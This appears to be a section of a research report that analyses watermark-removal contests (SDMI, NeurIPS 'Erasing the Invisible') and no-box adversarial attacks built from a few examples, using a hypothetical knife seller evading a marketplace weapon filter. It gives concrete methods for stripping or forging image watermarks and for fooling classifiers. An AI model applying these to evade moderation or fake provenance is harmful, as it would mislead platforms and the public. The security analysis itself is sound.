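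D and E were both meant to stop people from compiling their own CDs, but SDMI released different material for each. For D, participants received 100 genuine examples of a very short audio track that certified a CD, but the checking service was broken. From the examples alone, the group found that each track seemed to carry only 16 bits of information, repeated five times in different orders. That allows at most 65,536 different tracks, few enough to fit on one CD. For E, SDMI provided a checking service but no music. Dan Wallach, who led the Rice researchers, considered E pointless to attack. Wallach (2001) says that participants had much less information than they would have had about a deployed version. The group later heard hints that E could be beaten anyway, so the lack of samples may not have protected it.

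### The legal threat and the commercial product

Participants who beat a technology could claim part of a $10,000 prize if they agreed to keep the details secret. Felten's group gave up the prize so it could publish, and submitted a paper to an academic workshop.

In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Matthew Oppenheim (2001), an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten urging the group to withdraw the paper. He warned of action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing copy protection. He objected because Verance's watermark was "already in commercial use", in DVD-Audio discs and first-generation SDMI products. He argued that publishing the details would help people remove it from music already on sale.

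On 26 April, the day of the planned talk, Felten (2001) told the workshop that the group would not present its paper. In June, the researchers sued for the right to publish, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation. In the amended complaint, EFF (2001) said Technology A was believed to be Verance's, which is consistent with the patent. The RIAA denied that it would have sued, according to the case index in EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*. The group presented its paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August (IT World Canada). A federal court dismissed the case in November, and the researchers decided not to appeal after assurances that the threats would not be repeated.

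Oppenheim's letter makes this the clearest case so far of a contest exposing technology in commercial use, although the target appears to have been ordinary signal processing, not a trained model. However, Oppenheim had an interest in making the paper look dangerous, and he did not specify whether the discs on sale used the same echo pattern as the contest clips. If they used a different one, the group had exposed the general method but not a working key.

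Verance disputed that anyone had beaten its product. Its chairman, quoted in *Stardate 20010606.1603* (2001) on the blog USS Clueless, said SDMI had told the company that none of more than 150 attempts had succeeded, including those by Felten's group. This seems to contradict the checking service's results, but the two sides may have counted differently. According to Felten, SDMI may have counted only attacks that met its conditions for the prize, which his group had not tried to meet. The group also skipped a second phase, which SDMI presented as a test on other songs, because its design would have given participants no information. Felten offered to repeat the attacks on new clips under the original conditions, but Oppenheim declined.

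It is also unclear how much the contest helped would-be pirates. Craver and colleagues argue that SDMI gave participants less information than a pirate would have had. A pirate could buy a player containing a detector, collect many marked songs and work for longer than the contest's three weeks. A pirate could also leave the watermark in and repair the part damaged by compression, an attack the contest ruled out. An unmarked copy of the same song might have been harder to get, but an older CD of the recording could perhaps have served. If so, the contest mostly made the discovery happen sooner.

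### Averaging marked images without an original

An attacker who has no original can sometimes estimate the watermark by averaging many marked files. Suppose a watermark raises one particular pixel by 3 in every image. In four marked images this pixel has the values 143, 88, 170 and 91, which average 123. In four unrelated, unmarked images it has the values 101, 150, 92 and 137, which average 120. The difference is 3, the amount the watermark added.

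These numbers were chosen to work out neatly. With real images, four would rarely be enough, because the pixel varies far more between images than the watermark changes it. If its values have a standard deviation of σ and the attacker averages n marked and n unmarked images of a similar kind, the typical error is

σ · √(2/n)

For σ = 50, the error is about 35 with four images in each group, 7 with 100, and 1 with 5,000.

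A poor estimate of the pattern can still remove the watermark. If the estimate is δ + e, where δ is the true pattern and e is the error, subtracting it from a marked image x + δ leaves x − e. This removes the pattern however large the error is, but the error remains as a faint trace of the averaged images. Averaging more images therefore mainly improves the picture quality.

The experiments in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) fit this account. The researchers tested two audio watermarks and ten image watermarks, including Tree-Ring, which puts a ring-shaped pattern into the random noise from which an AI image generator starts. When they set Tree-Ring's detector to flag 1 per cent of unmarked images, it recognised every marked image. After they subtracted a pattern estimated from 5,000 images, it recognised 14 per cent. With a pattern estimated from only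 five images, it recognised 8 per cent, but small samples distorted the pictures more. For most of the watermarks, visible flaws almost disappeared when the attacker had more than 50 images and the matching originals. Without the originals, it took more than 100 images to remove most of the flaws.

An attacker can also add the estimated pattern to an unmarked image, and Tree-Ring's detector accepted such an image as watermarked. For a company that uses watermarks to identify its own AI-generated images, this may be worse than watermark removal, because someone could make a real photograph look like the company's output.

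Averaging fails in the same two situations as subtraction. Five of the image watermarks adapt to the content, and their detectors stayed more than 95 per cent accurate once the researchers had averaged enough images for the results to settle. Varying the key also weakens the attack. If only a third of the images have the pattern that adds 3 to our pixel, that pattern adds 1 to the average. Yang and colleagues found that mixing three Tree-Ring patterns raised the detector's score after the attack from below 0.2 to above 0.7. Guessing would score 0.5, so detection was still well short of reliable.

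### The "Erasing the Invisible" contest

"Erasing the Invisible", a later contest held at NeurIPS in 2024, invited people to remove invisible watermarks while preserving image quality. The organisers released the watermarked images without the originals. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding et al., 2025) records 298 teams and 2,722 submissions.

The contest had two tracks with 300 watermarked images each. In the "black-box" track, participants received no information about the watermarks. The contest's website, Erasing the Invisible, compares this to companies that keep their methods confidential. In the "beige-box" track, a label on each image named its watermarking method. A practice kit was also available, but its models, watermarks and images differed from those in the main phase, according to the site's *Getting Started* page. Teams could check their scores up to five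 times a day in each track.

The winning team explains the scoring in its own paper. The detection score was the share of attacked images that the detector still flagged, at a threshold meant to flag only 0.1 per cent of unmarked images. A second score, Q, combined eight measures of damage to the picture. With A as the detection score, the total was

√(A² + Q²)

and the lowest total won.

### Sorting images by their traces

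*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team won both tracks. In the black-box track, they examined all 300 images by eye, both as ordinary pictures and as Fourier spectra, which show how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in an image. They sorted the images into four groups and treated each group differently.

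| Visible trace | Images | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | Strong regeneration |
| Marks along the border | 49 | Neural network trained to overwrite a watermark |
| Circles in the Fourier spectrum | 49 | The same neural network method |
| Squares in the Fourier spectrum | 100 | Weak regeneration, then a sideways shift of seven pixels |

Regeneration here means adding random noise to an image and having an image generator remove it. The generator makes the image look like a typical picture again, and much of the watermark is lost in the process. Too much noise also changes the picture, so it helped to know which images needed only a little noise.

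After these treatments, the detector still flagged 4.3 per cent of the images, or about 13 of 300. The quality score was 0.136, compared with 0.158 and 0.177 for the next two teams. The winners could also remove watermarks that left no visible traces, but they had to regenerate those images more aggressively, which damaged them the most. The winners report that sorting the images worked better than using one setting for all of them, though they give no score for the single setting.

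Across both tracks, the top five teams removed the watermark from at least 89 per cent of images on average, according to Ding and colleagues.

### What the name of the method was worth

In the beige-box track, half of the images had a modified version of StegaStamp, a watermark that one neural network embeds and another reads. Yang and colleagues class StegaStamp as content-adaptive, so plain averaging should not work well on it. The organisers did not release any pairs either, but the winners could make their own because they knew the method's name and a StegaStamp encoder was publicly available.

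They generated 1,000 images and made two watermarked copies of each, one with a random 100-bit message and one with every bit of that message reversed. They then trained a network to turn the first copy into the second. The network learned how the watermark depends on the picture, which simple subtraction cannot capture. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Further steps repaired the colours and contrast.

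The other half had a variant of the Tree-Ring watermark. The winners just moved each of these images seven pixels sideways and restored the seven leftmost columns from the original file. Across the whole track, the detector still flagged 3.7 per cent of their images, and the quality score was 0.153.

The fifth-placed team needed even less effort to attack StegaStamp. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (Serzhenko, Khaertdinova et al., 2025) describes how the team read the hidden message with StegaStamp's decoder, reversed every bit and embedded the result with its encoder. This removed the original watermark from all 150 images, with a quality score of 0.130. These figures look better than the winners', but they presumably cover only the StegaStamp half of the track.

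For a company with a secret watermark, the name of the method may therefore be more sensitive than a few hundred marked images, since anyone who uses the company's image generator can produce such images. The name helps an attacker this much only if they can also get the marking software or something close to it, as participants could for StegaStamp. Neither StegaStamp nor Tree-Ring was a company's secret, so the contest shows how such an attack would work without exposing a particular product.

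### Later work

The organisers have since released the contest's images, evaluation tools and results. The winners' description also seems detailed enough for others to follow. *DSC261 Final Report* presents a re-implementation, made because there was no public code. The re-implementation matches or slightly improves on the winning entry in several measures of picture quality.

Samples of a particular watermark may matter less as image generators improve. *Vanishing Watermarks* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that regenerating an image with a diffusion model, the type of generator used in the contest, can erase watermarks designed to survive ordinary editing. The winners had already used this approach on the 102 images in which they found no traces. In 2024, however, when they regenerated images four times in a row, they lost much of the fine detail along with most visible traces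 of the watermarks.

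## Attacks built from a few released examples without querying the target

A watermarked file contains the signal that an attacker wants to find, whereas a photograph from the marketplace's validation data shows only what kind of picture the weapon filter handles and how the company labels it. To attack the filter without querying it, someone has to train a surrogate model on such photographs and hope that the attack transfers. That would be routine with 50,000 photographs, but three of the image contests described earlier released 1,000, 500 and ten images.

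Two research groups developed methods for small numbers of examples. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) used at most 20 images for each surrogate model. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 and reported coming within about three percentage points of an attacker who has all of the target's training data, but this result holds only under rather favourable conditions.

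### Why an ordinary surrogate model fails

Suppose a participant has 20 photographs, ten of knives and ten of permitted kitchenware, and trains a standard image classifier on them. The classifier has millions of parameters and can label 20 photographs correctly in many ways that have nothing to do with knives. If most of the knives lie on a wooden table, it may learn to recognise wood instead. This is overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data by relying on patterns that do not hold elsewhere. A participant who followed this classifier's gradient would then make the table look less like wood. The marketplace's filter learned from 100,000 photographs, so changing the table probably wouldn't affect its decision.

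Li and colleagues measured the effect with 20 images from two categories of ImageNet. Two standard types of network quickly learned their training images, but averaged 68.49 and 63.65 per cent accuracy on other images from the same categories, where guessing would give 50. The usual remedies, such as training on randomly altered copies of each image, helped only a little.

The attacks transferred badly too. The researchers altered 5,000 ImageNet images and tested them on eight classifiers trained on the full collection of 1.2 million. The attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy on these images only from 87.55 to 81.29 per cent.

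This was despite a generous limit on the changes. Li and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The 2017 NIPS contest never allowed more than 16.

### Redrawing one picture per category

Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with an auto-encoder, a network with an encoder that turns an image into an internal code and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Auto-encoders are normally trained to reproduce their input. This reduces overfitting, because the network has to reconstruct the whole image instead of predicting a single label, but it doesn't train the network to tell a knife from a pan.

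To supply that reason, the researchers changed the task. They picked one image at random from each category as its prototype and trained the network to output that prototype for every image in the category. Given any of the ten knives, it should draw the same knife, and given any of the ten pans, the same pan. Training minimises

L = (1/n) · Σ_i ‖Dec(Enc(x_i)) − x^(y_i)‖²

Here n is the number of images, x_i is the i-th image and y_i is its category, either 0 or 1. The prototypes are x^(0) and x^(1), Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences between pixels. A network can also have several decoders that share one encoder, each with its own pair of prototypes, and Li and colleagues used up to 20 decoders.

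Attacking this network takes an extra step, because it outputs a picture and not a category. The researchers turn the picture into a probability by comparing it with the prototypes. If p⁺ is the prototype of the image's own category and p⁻ is one from the other category, the attack maximises

−log [ exp(−λ‖Dec(Enc(x′)) − p⁺‖²) / (exp(−λ‖Dec(Enc(x′)) − p⁺‖²) + exp(−λ‖Dec(Enc(x′)) − p⁻‖²)) ]

where x′ is the altered image and λ is a scaling factor, which they set to 1. For example, if the output for a knife has a squared distance of 1 from the knife prototype and 3 from the pan prototype, the fraction in the brackets is 0.88. If the attacker alters the photograph until those distances are reversed, it drops to 0.12.

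The attacker does this in 200 small steps, which gives a first altered image x*. A further 100 steps improve the chance of transfer. They look for an image x′ that maximises

(Enc(x′) − Enc(x)) · (Enc(x*) − Enc(x))

The second factor is the direction in which the first attack moved the encoder's code. The second stage, an existing technique called the intermediate-level attack, alters the image to move the code as far as possible in that direction, within the same limit on each pixel.

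The table shows how often the eight target classifiers were still right. "Rotation" is another auto-encoder that Li and colleagues tried, which learns to turn rotated images upright without needing labels.

| Surrogate model | Target accuracy, changes up to 0.1 | Target accuracy, changes up to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| Ordinary classifier, 20 images | 81.29% | 81.64% |
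| Ordinary auto-encoder, 20 images | 57.78% | 65.13% |
| Rotation, 20 images | 45.35% | 53.43% |
| Prototypes with one decoder, 20 images | 33.94% | 45.73% |
| Prototypes with 20 decoders, 20 images | 31.26% | 43.11% |
| Classifier trained on 1.2 million images | 36.26% | 39.24% |

The prototype network classified 73.12 per cent of new images correctly, not much better than the ordinary networks, but its attacks were far more damaging than theirs. A surrogate therefore does not need to classify images accurately to produce effective attacks on the target.

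With changes of up to 0.1, the attack from 20 images beat the one from 1.2 million, but the order reversed at 0.08. The comparison also favored the 20-image attack, because Li and colleagues attacked the large model with the basic step-by-step method alone, without the second stage that an attacker with a well-trained surrogate could add.

The method is also laborious. Each surrogate covers two categories, must be trained on the image the attacker wants to alter, and takes up to 15,000 training steps. This matters little to someone who wants to list one knife, but it would be more of a problem for someone with thousands of pictures.

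### A test on a commercial face recogniser

Li and colleagues also tried the method on Clarifai's celebrity recognition service. They trained each surrogate on ten photographs of two people from LFW, a public collection of faces. For faces, they used the angle between two lists of numbers inside the network instead of pixel differences, much as face-recognition systems do.

Clarifai's service had recognised every original photograph, but it recognised only 15.40 per cent of them after changes of up to 0.1 and 33.67 per cent after changes of up to 0.08. The attacker sent no trial images, so each result comes from a single attempt per photograph.

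This is good evidence that an attack built from ten photographs can fool a deployed model. It is much weaker evidence for the value of data released by the model's owner, because the photographs did not come from Clarifai and anyone could have downloaded them. Li and colleagues also tried a version of ArcFace, a public face-recognition model that the IJCB organisers later used to make their attacks, as the surrogate. Clarifai's accuracy then fell to 14.29 per cent at the larger limit and 21.85 per cent at the smaller one. Building a surrogate from a few photographs therefore makes most sense for tasks that no public model covers.

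The attack also had an easy goal, since any wrong answer counted as a success. A celebrity could have used it to avoid recognition, but not to pass as a specific other person, as the 2022 face challenge required.

NeurIPS's public assessment of *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes the experiments as convincing. The conference chairs also asked Li and colleagues to discuss possible harms and whether publishing an attack without a defence was risky. In reply, the researchers suggested training models on the altered images, but they had not tested this.

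### Attacking only the early layers

Li and colleagues concluded that an ordinary classifier trained on a few images makes a poor surrogate. Sun and colleagues think this is true of the classifier as a whole but not of its first layers.

The first layers of an image classifier detect simple features such as edges, colours and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes and finally into categories. Edges look much the same in any collection of photographs, so a network can learn to detect them from very few images. Only the later layers need many examples, to learn categories such as knives. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first layers of a network trained on a few heavily altered images resembled those of one trained on millions.

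They therefore trained a small standard network, ResNet-18, on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, one per category. Sun and colleagues report that it labelled 96.38 per cent of its training images correctly but only 2.36 per cent of test images. They kept only its first block of layers, called φ below.

Without the later layers there is no category to attack, so the method needs a second photograph, called the guide, from a different category. To disguise a knife, the attacker might choose a frying pan as the guide. The attacker then looks for a permitted change that makes the knife's early features resemble the pan's:

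x′ = the image that minimises d(φ(g), φ(x′)), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photograph of the knife, g is the photograph of the pan, x′ is the altered knife photograph, and d is the distance between two sets of features. A person should still see a knife in x′. The attacker hopes that the target's early layers will also extract pan-like features from x′ and pass them to the later layers, which will then misclassify the image.

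### Allowing for differences from the target

The surrogate's early layers only approximate the target's, and the attacker cannot measure the error without access to the target. Sun and colleagues get around this by treating an error in the model as a change to the image.

Take a single pixel with value 50. Suppose the surrogate multiplies it by 2, which gives 100, and the target multiplies it by 2.2, which gives 110. The surrogate would also have arrived at 110 if the pixel had been 55. In general, if w is the surrogate's first layer and the target's first layer is w + wA for some matrix A, then

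(w + wA)x = w(x + Ax)

The attacker doesn't know A, but can prepare for the worst small change to the image. This leads to a min-max objective:

min over x′ of [ max over Δ₁ and Δ₂ of d(φ(g + Δ₂), φ(x′ + Δ₁)) ]

The altered knife x′ must stay within ε of the original, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ must be no larger than a second limit, τ. The computer alternates between finding the disturbances Δ₁ and Δ₂ that make the knife and the pan look as different as possible to the surrogate, and adjusting the knife so that the two look alike despite those disturbances. An attack that still works under these disturbances should also work on a target that differs moderately from the surrogate.

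The argument assumes that a suitable matrix A exists and that its effect is small enough for τ to cover. Without access to the target, nobody can check these assumptions directly, so the only evidence for them is whether the attack works.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on seven ImageNet classifiers, with changes of up to 0.1. The figures below are averages over the seven classifiers. All the attacks use the same procedure of many small steps.

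| Attack | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.99% |
| Ordinary attack on the whole surrogate, 1,000 images | 50.31% |
| Attack on its early layers | 26.69% |
| Attack on its early layers with the min-max objective | 17.37% |
| Ordinary attack on a surrogate trained on 1.2 million images | 14.25% |

Ignoring the later layers improved the attack most, cutting the targets' accuracy from 50.31 to 26.69 per cent with the same surrogate and the same 1,000 images. The researchers also tried attacking the network at different depths. The attack was much weaker at the last layer, as one would expect if that layer had learned little of use.

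The further drop to 17.37 per cent is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues added the min-max objective and changed the measure of distance between features at the same time. The comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

### How close a few images come to the full training data

The gap is 7.6 points if both attackers use their best option. The claimed three-point gap compares only the last two rows of that table, 17.37 and 14.25 per cent. The full-data surrogate did better with other attack procedures, the strongest of which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step and brought the targets' accuracy down to 9.74 per cent. None of the procedures that Sun and colleagues combined with their own method improved on 17.37 per cent.

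Other experiments by the same researchers also give different gaps:

| Comparison | 1,000 images, min-max method | Full training data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven classifiers, same procedure | 17.37% | 14.25% | 3.1 |
| Seven classifiers, best procedure for each | 17.37% | 9.74% | 7.6 |
| One further classifier, a ResNet-50 | 16.97% | 8.20% | 8.8 |
| Changes of up to 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 42.61% | 23.69% | 18.9 |

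The last row is probably the most relevant to a real attack. A change of 0.05 is about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, within the range that the 2017 NIPS contest allowed. At 0.05, the attacker with 1,000 images removed about 24 points of accuracy, compared with about 43 for the attacker with the full training data. Sun and colleagues also found a wide gap on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten categories.

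It is unclear whether people would notice a change of 0.1. Sun and colleagues argue from sample pictures that their changes are imperceptible. Li and colleagues used a different method with the same limit, and they warn that patterns resembling moiré (the ripples that appear in photographs of a screen) may be visible. A knife seller who expects a moderator to glance at the listing would be safe only with the smaller limit.

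So 1,000 images cannot replace the full training data when the changes must be subtle, but they are still much better than none. Someone who tried only the ordinary attack on the same surrogate could easily have concluded that the images were useless.

### Which method is better

Sun and colleagues report that their method beats that of Li and colleagues, lowering target accuracy to 17.37 per cent rather than 29.29. However, the second figure appears to be taken from Li and colleagues' paper, where the targets were much more accurate before the attack. The same seven types of classifier averaged 87.14 per cent in that paper and 66.99 per cent in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The difference was largest for a network called SENet, which started at 90.14 per cent for Li and colleagues and 51.28 per cent for Sun and colleagues.

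Measured by points lost, Li and colleagues' attack did more damage, 57.9 against 49.6. Measured by the share of correct answers lost, it did less, roughly 66 per cent against 74. (The second calculation assumes that an attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.)

The comparison is fairer for the additional ResNet-50 classifier, where Sun and colleagues list the same starting accuracy, 69.43 per cent, for both attacks. Their own attack reduced it to 16.97 per cent and the older one to 24.53 per cent. Their method seems to be better, though by a smaller margin than in the averages. It also needs only one surrogate for all categories instead of a new one for every pair. But Li and colleagues needed only 20 images, and the newer method would have much less to work with if a contest released so few.

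### The number of images and their labels

Sun and colleagues trained surrogates on different numbers of images to find out how much the size of a release matters, again allowing changes of up to 0.1.

| Images | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39.36% |
| 10 | 29.89% |
| 50 | 25.36% |
| 100 | 23.23% |
| 500 | 19.66% |
| 1,000 | 17.37% |
| 5,000 | 15.83% |
| 10,000 | 14.24% |

Most of the attack's strength comes from the first few images. If an organiser released 100 images instead of 1,000, the attack would be about six points weaker, and ten images would still be enough for an attack that more than halves the targets' accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that their method worked reasonably well with ten images or even two.

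A network cannot learn much about ImageNet from two images, so the result in the first row may mainly reflect how large the permitted changes are, since even random noise of that size would cause some mistakes. If so, the attack's success with tiny samples is better evidence that image classifiers are fragile than that the samples are valuable.

Removing the labels weakened the attack even less. Sun and colleagues trained another surrogate on 1,000 unlabelled images by teaching it to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same original. The attack reduced the targets' accuracy to 18.08 per cent, compared with 17.37 per cent with labels. An organiser who releases validation images but withholds their labels would therefore gain little protection against this kind of attack. The attacker still needs to know which pictures show knives and which show pans, but can tell by looking if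 they are photographs.

Labels are harder to replace when the owner applies its rules in unexpected ways, as Jigsaw's annotators did with toxic comments. Labels also matter for the prototype method, which uses them to choose which image the network should produce.

### Targets trained to resist attacks

Owners can make a model harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to its training data. Sun and colleagues tested three versions of the ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with changes to pixel values of up to 4 and up to 8, respectively, on a scale of 0 to 255.

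| | Ordinary training | Trained on changes up to 4 | Trained on changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.43% | 55.62% | 41.68% |
| 1,000 images, min-max method | 16.97% | 29.13% | 26.14% |
| Full training data | 8.20% | 48.11% | 38.24% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 24.53% | 39.62% | 35.87% |

Adversarial training almost stopped the attack that used the full training data. It was much less effective against the early-layer attack built from 1,000 images, which now did far more damage than the full-data attack. Sun and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The full-data attack may exploit quirks that ordinary classifiers share and that adversarial training removes, while the early-layer attack may distort edges and textures that any classifier needs.

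The attacks in this test could change each pixel by about 25, more than three times as much as the most resistant model was trained to withstand. An attacker who can make changes that large might succeed, but the result is weak evidence about changes within the range that the defence covers. The defence also reduced accuracy on unattacked images. The most resistant version got 41.68 per cent of them right, which few companies would accept in a product.

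Li and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained model. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 39.24 per cent, compared with 54.12 per cent for the ordinary surrogate trained on 20 images.

### From ImageNet to a contest

ImageNet makes attacks look easier than they would be against the marketplace's filter. It has 1,000 categories, many of them very similar, and any wrong answer counts as a success, even mistaking a meat cleaver for a letter opener. The filter has only two categories and might well class both objects as weapons. A knife seller needs the filter to class a knife as a non-weapon, which is a much bigger mistake, and neither paper measures how often the attacks cause one in a system like this.

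The examples released in a contest may also not cover the categories an attack needs. The malware contests, for instance, released only malicious files. The prototype method needs examples from two categories, and the early-layer method needs a guide example from another category, so the attacker would have to find harmless programs elsewhere.

The 2017 NIPS contest is a closer match, since it had as many practice images as Sun and colleagues used and the same kind of labels. However, its participants did not need such a method because they could use existing ImageNet classifiers.

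Neither group suggests contests as a source of examples. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can collect a few images from the target's field. Sun and colleagues mention attackers who have only unlabelled data for security or privacy reasons. They also mention someone attacking a self-driving car who has no test images from its maker but knows where the car drives and can get similar pictures there, so the attacker doesn't need the owner to release anything.

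### Later no-box attacks

*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) also trains auto-encoders on a limited number of unlabelled images. Each training step alters an image to confuse the auto-encoder, then teaches the auto-encoder to restore the original. The aim is a surrogate whose attacks also transfer to other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture.

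*Q-FAKER* (2025) applies a similar restriction to text. The attacker sees none of the target's outputs, trains the surrogate on a different dataset and gets one attempt per sentence. This is much like posting on a website that removes toxic comments and bans whoever posts them.

Another approach starts from a large public model instead of an untrained network. In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and their captions. Unmodified, CLIP was a worse surrogate than ordinary ImageNet models, although they had expected its broad training to make it an excellent one. CLIP separated cats from dogs well but placed individual breeds too close together, so it was little help in altering an image of one breed to be classified as another.

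The researchers solved this by training CLIP further on labelled images from the target's task, with a penalty that pushes the categories apart. They then trained a second network to produce the altered images. The extra CLIP training used test images, which the targets had not seen in their own training. A contest that released a labelled test set would provide the same kind of data.

The attack lowered the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers by 57 to 60 percentage points when it could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A vision transformer, which has a different design, lost only 24.92 points, but the best competing attack lowered its accuracy by just 9.80. On seven smaller datasets, models with adversarial training lost between 12 and 15 points on average. The experiments do not show how the attack would perform with only a handful of images.

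Hurtik and Sochor (2026) ran the most recent test of Li and colleagues' approach, using faces. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, they trained a small auto-encoder on 3,854 photographs of 400 people, none of whom appeared in the photographs they later attacked. They trained the network to draw the average of each person's photographs. They compared this attack with one that used an unmodified CLIP model and with a third that needs no surrogate or training images and replaces the fine detail in a photograph with designed noise.

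They measured success by how similar the altered photograph still looked to four face-recognition models, where 1 means no change.

| Attack | Changes up to 0.03 | Changes up to 0.06 | Changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | 0.803 | 0.628 | 0.401 |
| No training images | 0.817 | 0.632 | 0.408 |
| CLIP | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.636 |

The attack that used no data did practically as well as the one that used 3,854 photographs. If this holds for other tasks, a contest's examples would add very little to a no-box attack on images, at least when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. The two attacks might still differ when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, which Hurtik and Sochor did not test.

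In the same study, heavy image compression undid much of the damage. With changes of up to 0.1, the attack that needs no data lowered the similarity by 0.59. The loss fell to 0.12 when the altered photographs were compressed to 512 bytes with JPEG, and to 0.47 at 1,024 bytes. But compression to 512 bytes also gave honest users an error rate of 33.4 per cent in face matching, compared with 0.25 per cent at 1,024 bytes. Both file sizes are small enough for a barcode on an identity document. A website that compresses uploads to a more normal size would presumably remove much less of an attack.

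### Current commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on research models, and Hurtik and Sochor used face-recognition models that anyone can download. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a current commercial vision system against an attack built from a few examples. The experiment on Clarifai dates from 2020, and commercial models have changed a lot since.

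Attack results on research models may not carry over to deployed ones. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than research suggests, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test them. Those attacks query the target, so the attacker can adjust them along the way. An attacker without queries learns whether the surrogate was close enough only after uploading the photograph.

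## How much released data adds to what an attacker already has

An attack can work with only a few examples, and they need not come from the target's owner. Comparing two knife sellers would show what the owner's examples add. One trains a surrogate model on the 1,000 photographs from the contest, while the other downloads a public image model and collects photographs from a rival marketplace. No one appears to have run this comparison against a deployed model, so the evidence has to come from experiments that test parts of it.

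### Training a surrogate on similar data

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out what a surrogate has to get right. If an attacker uses the surrogate to choose a small change of size ε, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, ‖∇ℓ‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. The formula measures size as straight-line distance. If both gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the surrogate is as useful as the target. If they are 60 degrees apart, cos θ is 0.5 and the attack raises the loss half as much. The attacker cannot change ‖∇ℓ‖, which depends on the target, so better data can only help by turning the surrogate's gradient towards the target's.

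In one experiment, the target models learned to tell handwritten eights from nines. Each target trained on 5,900 images, and each surrogate trained on a different 5,900 from the same collection. The attacker sent no queries. A contest participant with held-out data would be in much the same position, because they would have correctly labeled examples from the same source but none of the training images.

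The researchers then cut the surrogates' data to 20 per cent, or 1,180 images. Attacks still transferred about as well as before when they were made on simple surrogates, whose training penalised complicated patterns and so made their gradients more stable. The main findings also held for Android malware detectors, which judged each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, so that the app would keep working.

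So about 1,000 examples may be plenty, at least for a task as easy as telling two digits apart. But every surrogate in these experiments used data from the same collection as its target, so the results can't show how much worse an attacker would do with data from a different source.

### Data from a different source

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (*Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, 2023) became interested in this problem while trying to test large technology companies' models. They needed data to train a surrogate model but did not know what data the companies had used.

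They set up three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and mistakes, and kept 10,000 images per set. They then trained 72 models, one for each combination of task, search engine, network architecture (three options) and class balance (four options). They ran nearly 13,000 tests, attacking these models with images altered to fool other models in the group and with some simple image edits.

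Architecture mattered most. Attacks did much better when the surrogate and the target shared an architecture, even if their images came from different search engines, and most largely failed when the architectures differed. Success also depended on the task. On the men and women task, the best attack fooled the target almost every time in half of the mismatch scenarios, whereas attacks on the bicycle classifiers transferred poorly.

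The evidence on the source of the data is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Success rates were nearly the same on images of cats and dogs, but on images of men and women, attacks on the Google-trained targets worked better. Those targets were also less accurate before any attack, so they may simply have been easier to fool. The comparison also doesn't show how much an attacker loses by using data from a different source than the target's, because the sources differ in both directions.

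Class balance had a clearer effect. When only 20 per cent of the target's training images belonged to one category, images from that category were easy to disguise, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Images from the larger category were very hard to disguise. If weapons were rare in the marketplace's training data, a knife seller would benefit without knowing the proportion, so it matters less that contest releases seldom reveal class balance.

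The researchers also tried edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring an image or drawing a black square on it. For each task, they made 336 comparisons between such an edit and an attack made on a surrogate. The simple edit worked better in 79 comparisons for bicycles, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women, mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrong may therefore gain little from having data. However, the most effective simple edit was the black square, which a moderator would notice.

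### Categories that only partly match

An outsider may also not know which categories the target uses. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs could collect photographs of people in pain, but medicine has many ways of classifying pain, and the hospital would not publish its own. Antivirus companies also differ in how they sort malware into families.

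The researchers split public image collections between a surrogate model and a target model. With CIFAR-100, each model learned 50 of the 100 categories. The two models shared between 2 and 100 per cent of their categories, and between none and all of their training images within those shared categories. Both models always had the same architecture and amount of data. The researchers repeated each combination five times and measured how far the attack lowered the target's accuracy on the shared categories.

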